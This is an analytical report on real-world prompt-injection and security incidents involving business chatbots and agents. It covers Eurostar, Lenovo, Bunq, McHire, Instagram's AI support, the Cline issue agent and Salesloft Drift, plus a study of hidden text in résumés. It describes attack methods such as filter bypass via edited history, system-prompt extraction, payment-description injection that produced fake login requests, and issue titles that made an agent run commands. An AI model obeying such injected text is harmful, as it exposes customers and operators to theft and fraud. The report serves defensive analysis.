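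Pen Test Partners, a British security firm, published its findings about Eurostar's chatbot on 22 December 2025. According to CX Today's *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds*, the website sent the whole conversation back to the server with every new message. The server checked only the newest message, so a user could alter the earlier ones and get past the content filter. Kaya and colleagues found the same weakness in other website chatbots. The testers could also make the chatbot reveal its standing instructions and run code in the chat window. The server accepted made-up conversation numbers too, but the testers didn't try to open other customers' chats.

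Eurostar told City AM (*Eurostar's new AI chatbot left customers exposed*) that the chatbot had never been connected to customer accounts and that no data had been at risk. The testers didn't show otherwise. A blogger at mldangelo, who works on Promptfoo, a tool for testing language models, argues that most of the findings weren't vulnerabilities, because nobody crossed a security boundary or showed any harm. The blogger also points out that Anthropic publishes the standing instructions of its consumer apps, but accepts that the site had one real flaw, of low severity. It displayed the model's output as web code without cleaning it first. As demonstrated, this let attackers run code only in their own browsers.

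The critique is persuasive about what Pen Test Partners proved, and the firm said the problems weren't desperately serious. It warned about what would happen if Eurostar later gave the chatbot access to bookings, SiliconANGLE (2025) reports. Companies do tend to add such features, and a filter that anyone can bypass is a poor basis for them.

Eurostar's handling of the report attracted nearly as much attention as the flaws. Pen Test Partners wrote to the company through its official disclosure programme on 11 June 2025, heard nothing, and reached its head of security through LinkedIn on 7 July. According to Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws*, Eurostar had apparently moved its reporting process to an outside supplier at around the time of the first email and said it had no record of that email. SiliconANGLE reports, more mildly than that headline,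 that a Eurostar security executive suggested continued attempts to draw attention to the problem could look like blackmail. Eurostar has since fixed the flaws. The number of published demonstrations depends partly on how companies treat the people who report flaws.

A similar display flaw had worse consequences at the computer maker Lenovo. Researchers found that text typed to Lena, Lenovo's customer service chatbot, could make it produce code that stole session cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in to a website. The prompt injection mattered because there was also an ordinary web flaw in how the chatbot's output was displayed. OECD's *Lenovo AI Chatbot Vulnerability Exposes Users to Cyberattacks* (2025), another AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, adds that attackers could have reached corporate systems. Lenovo patched the flaw.

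The security firm Blue41 tested the AI assistant in the app of Bunq, a bank with more than 20 million customers, and published the results in April 2026. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) explain that the attacker sent a customer €0.02 with instructions in the payment description. When the customer later asked about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and displayed what looked like a request from the bank to log in again. The message could mention the customer's real transactions, which made it far more convincing than an ordinary phishing email.

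The assistant worked for the customer, with the customer's permissions. No access check would have stopped the attack, because customers are entitled to see payments they have received. Bunq's filters could catch a crude injection, but this one looked like normal payment text and became harmful only when the assistant used it to write an answer.

Meta's rule for agent design exempts misleading answers as a "lower consequence" outcome. That exception looks too broad, at least for banks, because a false login request inside a bank's own app can cost a customer a lot of money. One practical drawback of the attack for criminals is that sending a payment requires a bank account, which is much easier to trace than an entry in a web form.

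Blue41 discussed several remedies with Bunq, including showing the assistant fewer payment descriptions, restricting the links in its answers and watching for unusual output. The two companies then confirmed that Bunq's changes had fixed the vulnerability. Blue41 published the case to advertise its services, but its account names the bank and says that both companies checked the fix.

In a case from July 2026, Rein Security said it had found a five-stage chain of weaknesses in a major retailer's AI shopping assistant that could let an attacker bypass its security controls, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* (2026). The retailer has not been named, so outsiders have little evidence beyond Rein's own account.

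Some companies pay for such reports. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire (2026) say in *Hacking AI customer service agents* that research on service agents, presented at the DEF CON 34 hacking conference, earned more than $50,000 in rewards over a few weekends.

### The McDonald's hiring portal

Job applicants' data can leak without prompt injection. Many McDonald's restaurants recruit through McHire, a website run by the vendor Paradox.ai, where a chatbot named Olivia asks applicants for their contact details and availability. In June 2025 the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry tried prompt injection on Olivia without success. They then found a login page for Paradox staff and guessed the password, one of the most common in the world.

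The password opened a test account for a restaurant that didn't exist. Carroll and Curry could then look up an application by its number, and the site didn't check whether the account was allowed to see it. By changing the number, they could read other applicants' names, email addresses, phone numbers and chats with Olivia. MITRE's message board example has the same fault.

Carroll and Curry estimated from the highest application numbers that about 64 million records were exposed. They opened only a few, and some people will have applied more than once, so the figure is an upper limit on the number of applicants. Paradox said that the researchers had viewed five candidates' details and that no other outsider had used the account. It admitted that it should have closed the test account, which nobody had used since 2019. Paradox fixed both flaws within about a day of the report, and McDonald's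 publicly blamed its vendor.

The chatbot collected the data but played no other part in the leak. An employer that tested Olivia thoroughly for prompt injection would have approved it without finding the problem.

### Sorting the cases by cause

Eight of these cases are clear enough to sort. In the table, "excess permission" means the agent could do more than its current task required.

| Case | Injected text | Excess permission | Missing identity check | Ordinary web flaw |
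|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jira (Cato) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Supabase (General Analysis) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| ServiceNow tickets (AppOmni) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| BodySnatcher (AppOmni) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, a shared credential |
| Eurostar (Pen Test Partners) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Lenovo | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Bunq (Blue41) | Yes | No | No | No |
| McHire (Carroll and Curry) | No | No | No | Yes, a weak password and a missing access check |

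Some of these entries are debatable. ServiceNow filed BodySnatcher in the public catalogue under "execution with unnecessary privileges", although it describes the flaw as impersonation. Both labels fit, because the attacker got in with a false identity and the agent's permissions determined how much damage the attacker could do.

Injected text appears in six of the eight cases, but only at Bunq was it enough for a serious attack by itself. In the other five, the harm depended on an older kind of mistake, or there was little or no harm. Security teams have known for decades to limit permissions, clean output before a browser displays it and give every customer a different secret. Judging by these cases, businesses could prevent much of the exposure with existing methods, even while prompt injection remains unsolved. The Instagram account takeovers, which real attackers carried out, support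 this conclusion because they also resulted from a missing check.

A good objection to this reading is that the support engineer in Cato's test had broad access to Jira before any agent arrived, and it did no harm because an engineer would ignore strange orders in a ticket. The access became excessive only when software that may follow such orders began to use it. A business that reviewed its staff's permissions in 2023 and found them sensible may therefore need to review them again with an agent in mind. AppOmni likewise thought the identity flaws behind BodySnatcher would have been minor without an agent to exploit.

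So the remedies are mostly old, but more places now need them. The sample is too small and skewed to estimate how many more. Researchers choose targets that interest them, and a conference is less likely to accept a talk about a weak password on a hiring portal than one about a bank's assistant misled by a two-cent payment. Ordinary flaws are therefore probably more common in these systems than the table suggests.

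## Confirmed attacks through support systems, and who carried them out

Some of the first people to misuse business chatbots in public were customers having fun. In December 2023 Chris Bakke, a technology entrepreneur, got the chatbot on a California Chevrolet dealer's website to agree to sell him a large SUV for one dollar. A month later a customer of the British parcel company DPD got its chatbot to swear and to write a poem about how bad the company was. Both companies took their chatbots down, and the dealer did not go through with the sale. These were direct prompt injections, and they did little harm because the chatbots could only reply with text.

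By 2026 some support agents could take actions as well as answer questions, which gave attackers more to gain. Intruders used Instagram's AI-assisted support to take over accounts, and someone compromised the coding tool Cline, probably through an AI agent that read public bug reports. Over roughly the same period, criminals stole data from helpdesks and CRM systems by older methods that did not involve misleading a model.

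### The Instagram account takeovers

In March 2026 Meta announced that it was extending AI support to all Facebook and Instagram accounts. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reports that the assistant could reset passwords and do other account maintenance, and Meta advertised it as offering "Solutions, not just suggestions". Users needed the help, because recovering a locked Instagram account could take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticketing system, according to a security blog quoted by Krebs on Security (2026).

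Attackers exploited High Touch Support, a Meta tool that helps people who can't get into their Instagram accounts. Users can ask it to email them a password reset link. The system did not check whether the email address matched one on the account, so a stranger could have the link for someone else's account sent to their own mailbox. Anyone who got in could see the owner's private messages, contact details, date of birth and linked accounts. Meta told Nebraska's attorney general in a letter dated 5 June that it did not know what personal information, if any, the intruders had looked at.

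Meta's filing in Maine, recorded in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), lists 20,225 people affected, 30 of them in Maine. It dates the breach to 17 April and Meta's discovery of it to 31 May, so the flaw was open to attackers for at least six weeks. It may have been open longer. Futurism's *Pretty Please* cites a report by 404 Media that messages on Telegram suggested people had known of the flaw for several months. Meta announced the tool only in March, so this would be hard to explain unless some users had it earlier or the flaw was older than the announcement.

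Like Meta's count for Nebraska, the figure of 20,225 is an upper limit on the number of compromised accounts, as SecurityWeek explained. It covers people whose password somebody had reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose account an intruder had probably entered. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, in the newsletter this week in security, instead presented the figure as a minimum, reporting that Meta had notified "at least" 20,225 people of a compromise. Meta's count also leaves out people whose password an attacker reset without getting into the account, so it's a poor measure of how many people the attackers targeted.

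In those cases, two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity after the password, determined whether attackers could get into an account. Meta wrote that an intruder could log in only if the owner had not switched it on. The hackers who released a video of the method also said that it had failed against every account with this protection. Krebs on Security concluded that even a code sent by text message, the weakest kind Instagram offers, would probably have stopped the attack. Futurism instead reported that the attackers completed two-factor authentication by changing the email address, but it probably confused the second check at login with the one-time code that the support system emailed during the reset.

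Meta says that on the day it discovered the attacks, it switched off the tool and cancelled every outstanding reset link the faulty code had produced. It then locked the affected accounts behind a security check and told their owners to choose new passwords. It promised to fix the address comparison and review similar recovery systems on its other platforms before bringing the tool back. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that attacks continued after Meta had announced a fix. Intruders who were already in an account could have kept using it until Meta locked it, which might explain the reports, but Meta has not addressed them. According to the Maine filing, Meta notified users on 19 June, almost three weeks after it discovered the attacks.

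The attackers seem to have had at least two motives, political and financial. Pro-Iranian hackers released the video on Telegram, and the account that posted it also linked to pictures of what they had done to their victims' accounts. The Instagram accounts of the Obama White House and of the US Space Force's most senior enlisted member had briefly shown pro-Iranian images and messages. The same Telegram account said that hackers had taken several very short usernames, which collectors prize, and estimated their resale value at more than half a million dollars. The Next Web reports that people advertised stolen usernames for sale in Telegram channels, and SecurityWeek reports that some high-profile accounts were sold.

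The valuation comes from the hackers themselves, who had good reason to exaggerate it. It also doesn't show that the political hackers and the sellers were the same people, because several Telegram channels were sharing the method by the end of May. Famous accounts and those with short usernames can make up only a small part of the 20,225 accounts. The other intruders' motives are unknown. They could have used an ordinary account to send scams to the owner's friends, for example, or to read an acquaintance's messages, and neither use would attract a journalist's attention.

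### Whether anyone tricked the chatbot

Meta blames separate code for the takeovers, but much of the press gave a different account. This Week in Security wrote that hackers "repeatedly tricked" the chatbot. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the network company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that AI bots are as eager to help as human support staff and as vulnerable to persuasion and trickery.

If the chatbot was tricked, Meta would need to train it to be more suspicious, filter what users type and hire testers to try to manipulate it. If Meta is right, none of that would have helped. Instead, a programmer has to add the missing check, and a tester has to try the wrong address on every route to a reset.

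The published evidence favours Meta on this point. The messages in the hackers' videos were plain requests, with no cover story or hidden instructions. 404 Media wrote in its headline that the hackers "simply asked", which is not the same as tricking. Willison (2026) thought the case hardly counted as prompt injection. It is also a reasonable guess that a human employee using software that accepted any address would have sent some of the same links.

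Meta had an interest in this version of events, since it was promoting AI support to the public. The claim that the tool "functioned as intended" also depends on counting only the part that holds the conversation as the tool. To the owner of a stolen account, the chatbot and the code behind it were one product. A company that tests them separately can pass both, because the chatbot's testers assume that the code will reject a bad address, and the code's testers assume that only valid requests will reach it.

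Willison drew a different lesson, that a support bot should not be able to hand over an account in one step, because even a correct check leaves a lot depending on a single line of code. A waiting period, or a warning sent to the old address with a button to cancel, would have given owners a chance to stop the theft and would have produced thousands of complaints within days. It would also delay honest users who are locked out and in a hurry. The fix that Meta describes has a different drawback. A system that rejects every unfamiliar address can't help people who have lost access to their old mailbox, who are among those most in need of account recovery. 404 Media found users with stolen accounts who said they had no way to reach a human.

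### The Cline compromise

On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, anyone with a free account can open an "issue" on a public project, like a helpdesk ticket, to report a bug or ask for a feature. Cline is an open-source AI coding tool with five million installs, according to its makers. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added an AI agent, built on Anthropic's Claude, to read each new issue and write the first response.

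In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan, 2026) found that the agent had far more power than its job needed. Any GitHub user could trigger it by opening an issue, the issue's title went straight into its instructions, and it could run commands on the machine where it worked. That machine shared storage with the system that published new versions of Cline, so an attacker who controlled the agent could try to reach the credentials for publishing software to Cline's users.

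Khan tested only the first part of this route, using a copy of the Cline project and a personal Claude account. Khan wrote an issue title that got the agent to run a command Khan had chosen, and it worked in every attempt. Khan argued that the rest of the route, from the agent to the publishing credentials, would work based on how GitHub works and on Khan's earlier research, for which Khan had already released a tool. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, an entry in a public catalogue of AI failures, includes Khan's later statement that none of the testing took place on Cline's own repository.

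Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026 and then tried two email addresses, a developer and the chief executive. Nobody at Cline replied for more than five weeks. Khan published on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent the same day.

Someone else had already attacked Cline. Between 31 January and 3 February, its nightly publishing runs had failed in an unusual way that Khan recognised as a sign of the tool Khan had released. On 10 February an anonymous person wrote to Khan, claiming to have working credentials for publishing Cline. Cline replied that it had replaced them all and found no unauthorised releases. But it had deleted the wrong credential and left the stolen one active. On 17 February the intruder used the stolen credential to publish a version of Cline's command-line program.

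The altered version installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, on the user's computer without asking. Cline described OpenClaw as harmless and said it had found no evidence that user data was exposed. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the public security advisory, lists the release at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time. The security firm StepSecurity, whose report the AI Incident Database excerpts, detected it 14 minutes later. Cline took about eight hours to publish a clean version. Another firm, Socket, put the program's downloads at around 90,000 a week. At an even rate, that would mean roughly 4,000 downloads of the altered version.

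Cline has acknowledged the theft of the credential and the unauthorised release, so both are certain. The intruder probably got in by prompt injection, but this is unconfirmed. Khan called the issue-reading agent the most obvious way in but said it was unclear whether the intruder had used it, and the AI Incident Database writes that the intruder "reportedly" did. The newsletter post *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* states it as fact. It also says that the intruder, whom it calls a bug hunter, came across Khan's test copy in public before Khan was ready to publish. If so, Khan's research helped the intruder, but only because Cline had left Khan's report unanswered.

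The Cline attack is the best evidence so far that a real intruder has used text in a public submission to take control of a business's AI agent, although Cline is a software company and its issue queue isn't a customer database. Khan proposed letting the agent read and comment but not run commands, and keeping valuable credentials on systems that the agent can't affect. Both remedies would suit any helpdesk. Cline more or less adopted the second and stopped using the agent for the time being.

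### Tickets written for people, and stolen tokens

So far, criminals who submit false tickets have mostly aimed them at human readers. In November 2025 the security firm ReliaQuest published *Is Zendesk Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters' Latest Campaign Target?*, which describes fraudulent tickets sent to businesses' real Zendesk portals. The tickets posed as urgent requests from system administrators or as password problems, and were meant to trick support staff into installing malware that gave the senders remote control of their computers. ReliaQuest also found more than 40 web addresses imitating Zendesk, some with fake login pages for stealing passwords.

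ReliaQuest is more confident about the web addresses than about the tickets. It says only that it has "evidence to suggest" the tickets were sent, and it names no business infected through one. The addresses resembled those from an earlier campaign against Salesforce customers by Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters, a loose collective of mostly English-speaking criminals, but ReliaQuest considers it a realistic possibility that imitators were responsible. A Zendesk spokesperson, quoted by TechCentral.ie, replied that the company watches for phishing sites, fraudulent domains and misuse of its trademarks, but didn't mention tickets.

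Attackers target helpdesks for the information customers send them. In September 2025 attackers breached the Zendesk-based support system of the chat service Discord and took names, email addresses, billing information and images of government identity documents. ReliaQuest reports that this attack was also attributed to the collective. An AI agent with access to a helpdesk's old tickets can search the same kind of material.

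The largest known theft of CRM data through an AI product used stolen authentication tokens and did not involve anyone talking to the AI. These tokens are digital keys that let one program into another without a password. The product, Drift, is a chat agent that businesses put on their websites to turn visitors into sales leads, and it needs the tokens to save those leads in the business's Salesforce records. The tokens were stolen from Salesloft, the company that owns Drift, which held them for all its customers.

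Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) traced the theft for Google's threat intelligence group in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*. From 8 to 18 August 2025, the intruder used the tokens to export large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce systems, including support cases, customer accounts, users and sales opportunities. The intruder then searched the data for passwords and keys to cloud services. Google believes the intruder mainly wanted these credentials, which would open further systems. Support cases are a good place to find them, since customers sometimes paste a password into the description of a technical problem.

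Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August, but Krebs on Security (2025) notes that Salesloft asked customers that day to reconnect the product without disclosing the theft. Google explained the theft on 26 August. On 28 August, it warned that the stolen tokens also covered other services connected to Drift and that the intruder had read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

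The break-in had started months earlier. Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, found that the intruder had been inside a Salesloft GitHub account from March to June 2025 and had later reached Drift's cloud systems and the tokens, according to The Record. As with the McDonald's hiring portal, testing the chatbot for prompt injection would have missed the problem. Drift's customers could have limited the damage by giving Drift access to fewer records and by setting an alert to go off if a program that normally adds leads started exporting everything. Every agent that a business connects to its CRM needs a similar credential, so the more agents the business buys, the more outside companies hold credentials to its CRM.

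Nobody has shown who did it. A Telegram channel using the collective's name repeatedly took credit but gave no proof, and Austin Larsen of Google told Krebs on Security that its members seemed to know only what was already public. Google tracks the intruder under a separate label. In the preceding months, a different group had phoned employees and persuaded them to connect a malicious app to their company's Salesforce system. This led to breaches at Adidas, Allianz Life, Qantas and Google, which lost data from one of its Salesforce systems.

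Attackers have taken CRM data on a large scale, both through phone calls and with stolen tokens. The prompt injections that researchers demonstrated on Salesforce lead forms would have yielded similar records, usually from one company at a time.

### Injection tools on offer

In 2026 security firms began to report that criminals were becoming interested in indirect prompt injection. The reports mix attempted attacks with products that somebody hopes to sell, and the two deserve different weight.

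Two reports describe observed use. *Fooling AI Agents*, published earlier in the year by Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, describes injections found on live web pages. According to Proofpoint's summary, one was a scam page with text in its code meant to persuade an AI advertisement reviewer to approve it. Employers and insurers are in a similar position when a model judges material submitted by someone who wants a favourable judgement rather than stolen data. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text intended to make visiting AI agents send cryptocurrency payments. Such pages show that their owners attempted an attack, but confirming that an agent paid would require a victim's records.

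Most of the evidence on tools for sale comes from Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, also from July. The email security firm watched closed criminal forums and found sellers offering software that writes injections into emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. The PDF generator matters most for businesses that take public submissions, because résumés, repair estimates and medical reports commonly arrive as PDFs. Proofpoint's example, a sample confidentiality agreement, passed a virus scan because only its text was harmful.

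Proofpoint examined what the tools produce, which most reports on criminal forums don't do. It still calls the methods experimental, and it doubts that an agent would read the text in one of the PDFs, given where the tool had put it. Although the firm sells email security and expects such attacks soon, it acknowledges that the vast majority of reporting on prompt injection so far comes from research and speculation, and that criminals have changed their habits less than many security leaders expected. It says this is because attacking people still works very well.

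There are general reasons to discount such advertisements. Rapid7, another security firm, has studied the criminal market for AI tools and says that one product's abilities, like those of many similar products, have had limited independent verification. The best-known brand, WormGPT, closed in August 2023, and copycats have used its name ever since. Someone selling a $150 subscription needs customers to believe the product works, but has little to lose if it doesn't. The advertisements are evidence that some criminals think there is demand for these tools, but not yet that anyone has robbed a business with one.

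### Skill, cost, motive and time to discovery

The Instagram attackers needed almost no skill. Once the instructions were on Telegram, anyone with an email address could follow them for free. Cline's intruder had to understand how software projects build and publish releases, but Khan's tool was public and GitHub accounts are free. The Drift thief was the most capable of the three and spent months inside Salesloft's systems, but none of them seems to have invented anything. Khan says the parts of the Cline attack were all well documented and became dangerous in combination.

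The confirmed attacks differ from the researchers' demonstrations, which often relied on clever ways of getting data past a control. The most likely reason is that researchers build their reputations by finding something new, while criminals can earn just as much from an old method and have less to learn. If so, prompt injection will become common among criminals when it is cheaper than a phone call, and the $150 subscriptions may be an early sign that someone is trying to bring the price down.

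The people who traded usernames did it for money, as probably did those who searched the Drift data for credentials, while those who defaced accounts had political motives. The motive of Cline's intruder is less clear. They could have sent malicious code to a great many programmers but instead installed a free program that Cline considered harmless, perhaps as a joke, a demonstration or a trial run. Applicants who hide text in their résumés and claimants who send in false photographs also have a motive, but they want a job or a payment for themselves rather than a customer database.

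How long an attack lasted depended largely on whether the attacker did something conspicuous. Meta discovered the Instagram flaw on 31 May, the day word of it spread across Telegram and during the weekend when hackers defaced two famous accounts. In the six weeks before that, the takeovers had apparently set off no alarm that led Meta to the cause. Outsiders caught the altered version of Cline, which was public, within 15 minutes. The theft of the credential behind it had gone unnoticed for about a week and might have stayed unnoticed without Khan. Salesloft noticed a problem twelve days after the Drift exports began and about five months after the intruder first entered its GitHub account.

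If attackers who draw attention to themselves are more likely to be discovered, the known cases will over-represent them, and the low skill of the Instagram attackers may partly reflect which intruders post videos of themselves. Someone who used a lead form to copy a competitor's customer list would have no reason to boast. US state laws add to the bias by requiring companies to report breaches of personal data, which is why the public knows how many Instagram accounts were affected. A wrongly granted refund or an undeserved job interview usually exposes nobody's data, so the company can deal with it privately.

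Some errors instead make prompt injection seem more common than it was. Headlines accurately described the Drift theft as a breach at an AI chatbot maker, but that wording can lead readers to count it as an attack on a chatbot. Many accounts of the Instagram case attribute it to attackers persuading a gullible model.

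## Measurements of real job applications and website chatbots

Known attacks are a skewed sample, so checking a large number of ordinary submissions or websites is a better way to judge how common the problem is. Two research teams have done this, one with job applicants' résumés and the other with website chatbots, many of them run by small organisations.

### Searching résumés for hidden text

A PDF can contain text that software reads but a person can't see, such as white letters on a white page. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) searched for such text in 196,682 real résumés from hireEZ, a company that sells recruiting software. Of these, 83,277 came from a hireEZ product that matches applicants to jobs, and they date from July 2024 to November 2025. The other 113,405 came from several suppliers' applicant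 tracking systems and go back to July 2019.

The team built two detectors that compare what a person would see with what a computer extracts. The rule-based detector searches for text too small or faint to read, then uses a language model to assess whether the passage looks like a deliberate attempt to influence screening. The image-based detector uses a model to compare pictures of the pages with the extracted text and identify any text missing from the pictures.

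Both detectors produced a result for 62,029 résumés from the matching product. The researchers then checked samples by hand.

| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked by hand | Deliberate hidden text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Rule-based detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Image-based detector only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

The false alarms included decorative lettering and fragments of watermarks, and the image-based detector sometimes flagged visible text as hidden. The researchers used the rule-based detector for the full count. About 86% of its alerts were correct, compared with 93% for the image-based one, but the rule-based detector could process all the résumés for about $20 instead of $2,680.

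The detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%. Zhang and colleagues call this a conservative lower bound because the detector misses some cases. It is a reasonable estimate, but false alarms inflate it, so it has not been shown to be a minimum. A hand check of 100 résumés that neither detector flagged found no missed cases. This is reassuring, but with so small a sample, the miss rate among unflagged résumés could still be as high as about 3%, and at that rate the missed cases would outnumber those found.

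hireEZ took part in the research and now uses both detectors in its product, so it benefits if employers worry about hidden text. The team has released its code but can't release the résumés, which means that outsiders can test the method only on other data.

### Whether it is spreading, and among whom

Hidden text became more common and then less common, according to the study's detailed results, although its summary describes a noticeable increase over the past one to two years. In the tracking systems, the share of résumés with hidden text stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the matching product, it fell from around 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025.

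Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and that fear of getting caught caused the fall. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers tested neither. Applicants may also have begun hiding text in ways the detector misses.

A Duke University article publicizing the study, *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), gives a more dramatic picture, reporting that the numbers rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. This appears to refer to the number of résumés with hidden text, not their share. If the share fell by a third while the number rose that much, the total number of résumés must have grown about tenfold. The increase therefore reflects the growth of hireEZ's product more than any change in applicants' habits, though the extra cases still have to be dealt with.

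Differences between groups of applicants were small. In the matching product, the rate was 1.26% among people with a master's degree and 1.07% among those with a bachelor's. It was 1.29% in Asia, 1.23% in Europe and 1.01% in North America. Entry-level and executive applicants had above-average rates in both sets of résumés, and managers had the lowest. The rate among people with doctorates was under 0.6%, but that figure is based on only twelve cases.

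Applicants to technology companies supplied the most cases because there were so many of them, and their rate was close to average. Marketing and project management had somewhat higher rates in both sets. Rates in fields such as real estate and entertainment appeared higher still, but were based on too few cases to be reliable. These patterns don't help an employer pick out individuals, since even the experience group with the highest rate, applicants with 15 to 20 years' experience, had a rate of only 1.40%. Treating applicants from some regions with more suspicion would also risk violating discrimination law.

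### Keyword stuffing and prompt injection

More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained hidden lists of skills, descriptions of experience, qualifications or requirements copied from the job advertisement, but no instruction to a model. Zhang and colleagues call this "data injection" and count it as a kind of prompt injection.

Applicants hid text in résumés before language models read them. Older tracking systems searched for keywords, so people added matching ones in invisible text. Fortune (2024) noted that this white-text trick had been around for years. An executive at the staffing firm ManpowerGroup guessed that it might account for 10% or 15% of the difference between an accepted résumé and a rejected one. This older practice presumably explains most of the steady rate that Zhang and colleagues found from 2019 to 2023.

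Hidden keywords don't fit the usual sense of prompt injection, because a model that credits an applicant with a skill listed in hidden text is still performing its assigned task, but with evidence that no human reader can see. Hiding keywords is closer to submitting a false photograph with an insurance claim. The keywords may be true, though, since the study didn't check whether the applicants had the skills they listed.

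However, there is a good case for the broader definition, because hidden keywords may work better than hidden commands. Many screening systems first sort a résumé into fields such as skills and education. A command fits none of these fields and may be dropped, while an invented qualification counts toward the score. An employer who looked only for commands would miss the form of cheating more likely to work.

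The numbers depend heavily on the definition. Explicit instructions made up 9.5% of the flagged résumés in the matching product and 4.3% in the tracking systems, or about 139 résumés (0.07% of the total). The split is approximate because a language model sorted the résumés. Kingery's article states that at least 1% of résumés contained hidden instructions, which overstates the figure more than tenfold.

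Hidden instructions may be becoming more common, even though hidden text as a whole is not. They appeared in about 0.11% of résumés from the matching product, which are all recent, and in about 0.04% of those from the tracking systems. But the two sets of résumés also came from different sources, so time may not explain the whole difference.

The applicants who wrote instructions showed little technical skill. About 28% simply made a request, and about 60% combined several well-known tricks. None used the computer-generated strings of apparent nonsense that researchers create to defeat a particular model.

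Software built to detect prompt injections did badly on these résumés. Zhang and colleagues tried three general-purpose detectors on a test set of 10,000 résumés, of which 100 contained hidden text. Two detectors found only five and seven of the 100. The third found 87 but raised so many false alarms that fewer than one alert in a hundred was correct. Hidden text such as a list of programming languages looks harmless and is suspicious only because a person can't see it.

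Comparing a résumé's visible page with its extracted text catches both hidden commands and hidden keywords, which limiting an agent's tools would not stop. The rule-based version of this check costs about a hundredth of a cent per résumé.

### A vacancy with 500 applicants

If 500 people apply for a job and each résumé independently has a 1% chance of containing hidden text, the employer should expect about five résumés with hidden text. The chance of receiving at least one is over 99% (1 − 0.99^500).

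Explicit instructions are much less likely. The rate across the whole study, 0.07%, gives about a 30% chance of at least one among the 500, and a rate of 0.1% gives about 39%. The rate in the matching product, 0.11%, gives about 43% and may be the better guide to a vacancy today.

Some applicants copy the same video or use the same template, so their choices aren't independent and hidden text probably clusters in certain vacancies. The average would still be five per 500 applicants, but more vacancies would have none and a few would have many.

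Few applicants get an interview, so even five résumés with hidden text among 500 could matter. *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications* (Kitson, 2026) quotes Daniel Chait, chief executive of the hiring platform Greenhouse, who says five in every 100 applicants get one. At that rate, this vacancy would lead to 25 interviews. If hidden text got all five of its users an interview, they would take a fifth of the places.

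Zhang and colleagues measured only attempts, so they can't say whether the hidden text got anyone an interview. Their résumés came without hiring decisions, and they chose not to test the hidden text on live systems because that might have harmed real applicants. According to Kingery, people make all of hireEZ's final screening decisions, so a recruiter could notice a résumé that was scored too high.

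### What employers detect and applicants admit

Greenhouse separately estimated the same figure, that 1% of the résumés it reviewed in the first half of 2025 contained a trick of this kind, according to The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article. Greenhouse handles about 300 million applications a year, so a 1% rate would mean about three million résumés.

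The same article reports a much higher figure from ManpowerGroup, which finds hidden text in about 100,000 résumés a year, or roughly 10% of those it scans with AI. Max Leaming, who runs the firm's data science, told Dodds (2025), in *Can AI ‘prompt-injections’ actually help you land a job interview?*, that the 10% applied to résumés scanned by a new AI system and that the share of all résumés was probably in single digits. ManpowerGroup counts any hidden text, some of which may be the harmless kind that Zhang's team had to exclude. Its applicants may also differ from hireEZ's.

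Surveys produce even higher figures. Greenhouse's *An AI Trust Crisis* (2025) reports that 41% of 1,200 American job seekers admitted using hidden text to get past AI filters. This is hard to reconcile with finding hidden text in only 1% of résumés. If everyone sent the same number of applications, both figures could be right only if those who admitted using hidden text did so in about one application in 40. Some probably tried it once or twice, and others may have misunderstood the question and admitted to ordinary keyword tailoring. The counts of actual résumés deserve more trust than the survey.

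In the same survey, 22% of American hiring managers had caught applicants hiding prompt injections. A year later, Kitson reported that 25% of employers in a Greenhouse survey of 500 people in the UK and Ireland had seen hidden text aimed at AI reviewers. The two surveys covered different countries, so they don't show an increase. The 25% is a share of employers, not of résumés. If 1% of résumés contained hidden text, almost every employer with several hundred applicants would receive some, so the survey suggests that most employers don't notice it. More employers, 55%, had seen applicants claim skills they lacked.

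Tom Oliver, who was 23, hid a line of text in his job application after getting the idea from TikTok. He saw nothing wrong with it, since recruiters were using AI too. Louis Taylor, the recruiter, found the line by turning all the text black, and Oliver didn't get the job. Fame Razak, a technology consultant in London, received five interview invitations within days of adding hidden text, but at least one recruiter found it and rejected the application.

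A recent graduate had the most striking results, with one interview from about 60 ordinary applications and six from about 30 with hidden text. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, but the jobs or the season may have differed, and journalists are more likely to hear from people whose trick worked. The graduate asked the newspaper for anonymity because their new employer didn't know about the hidden text.

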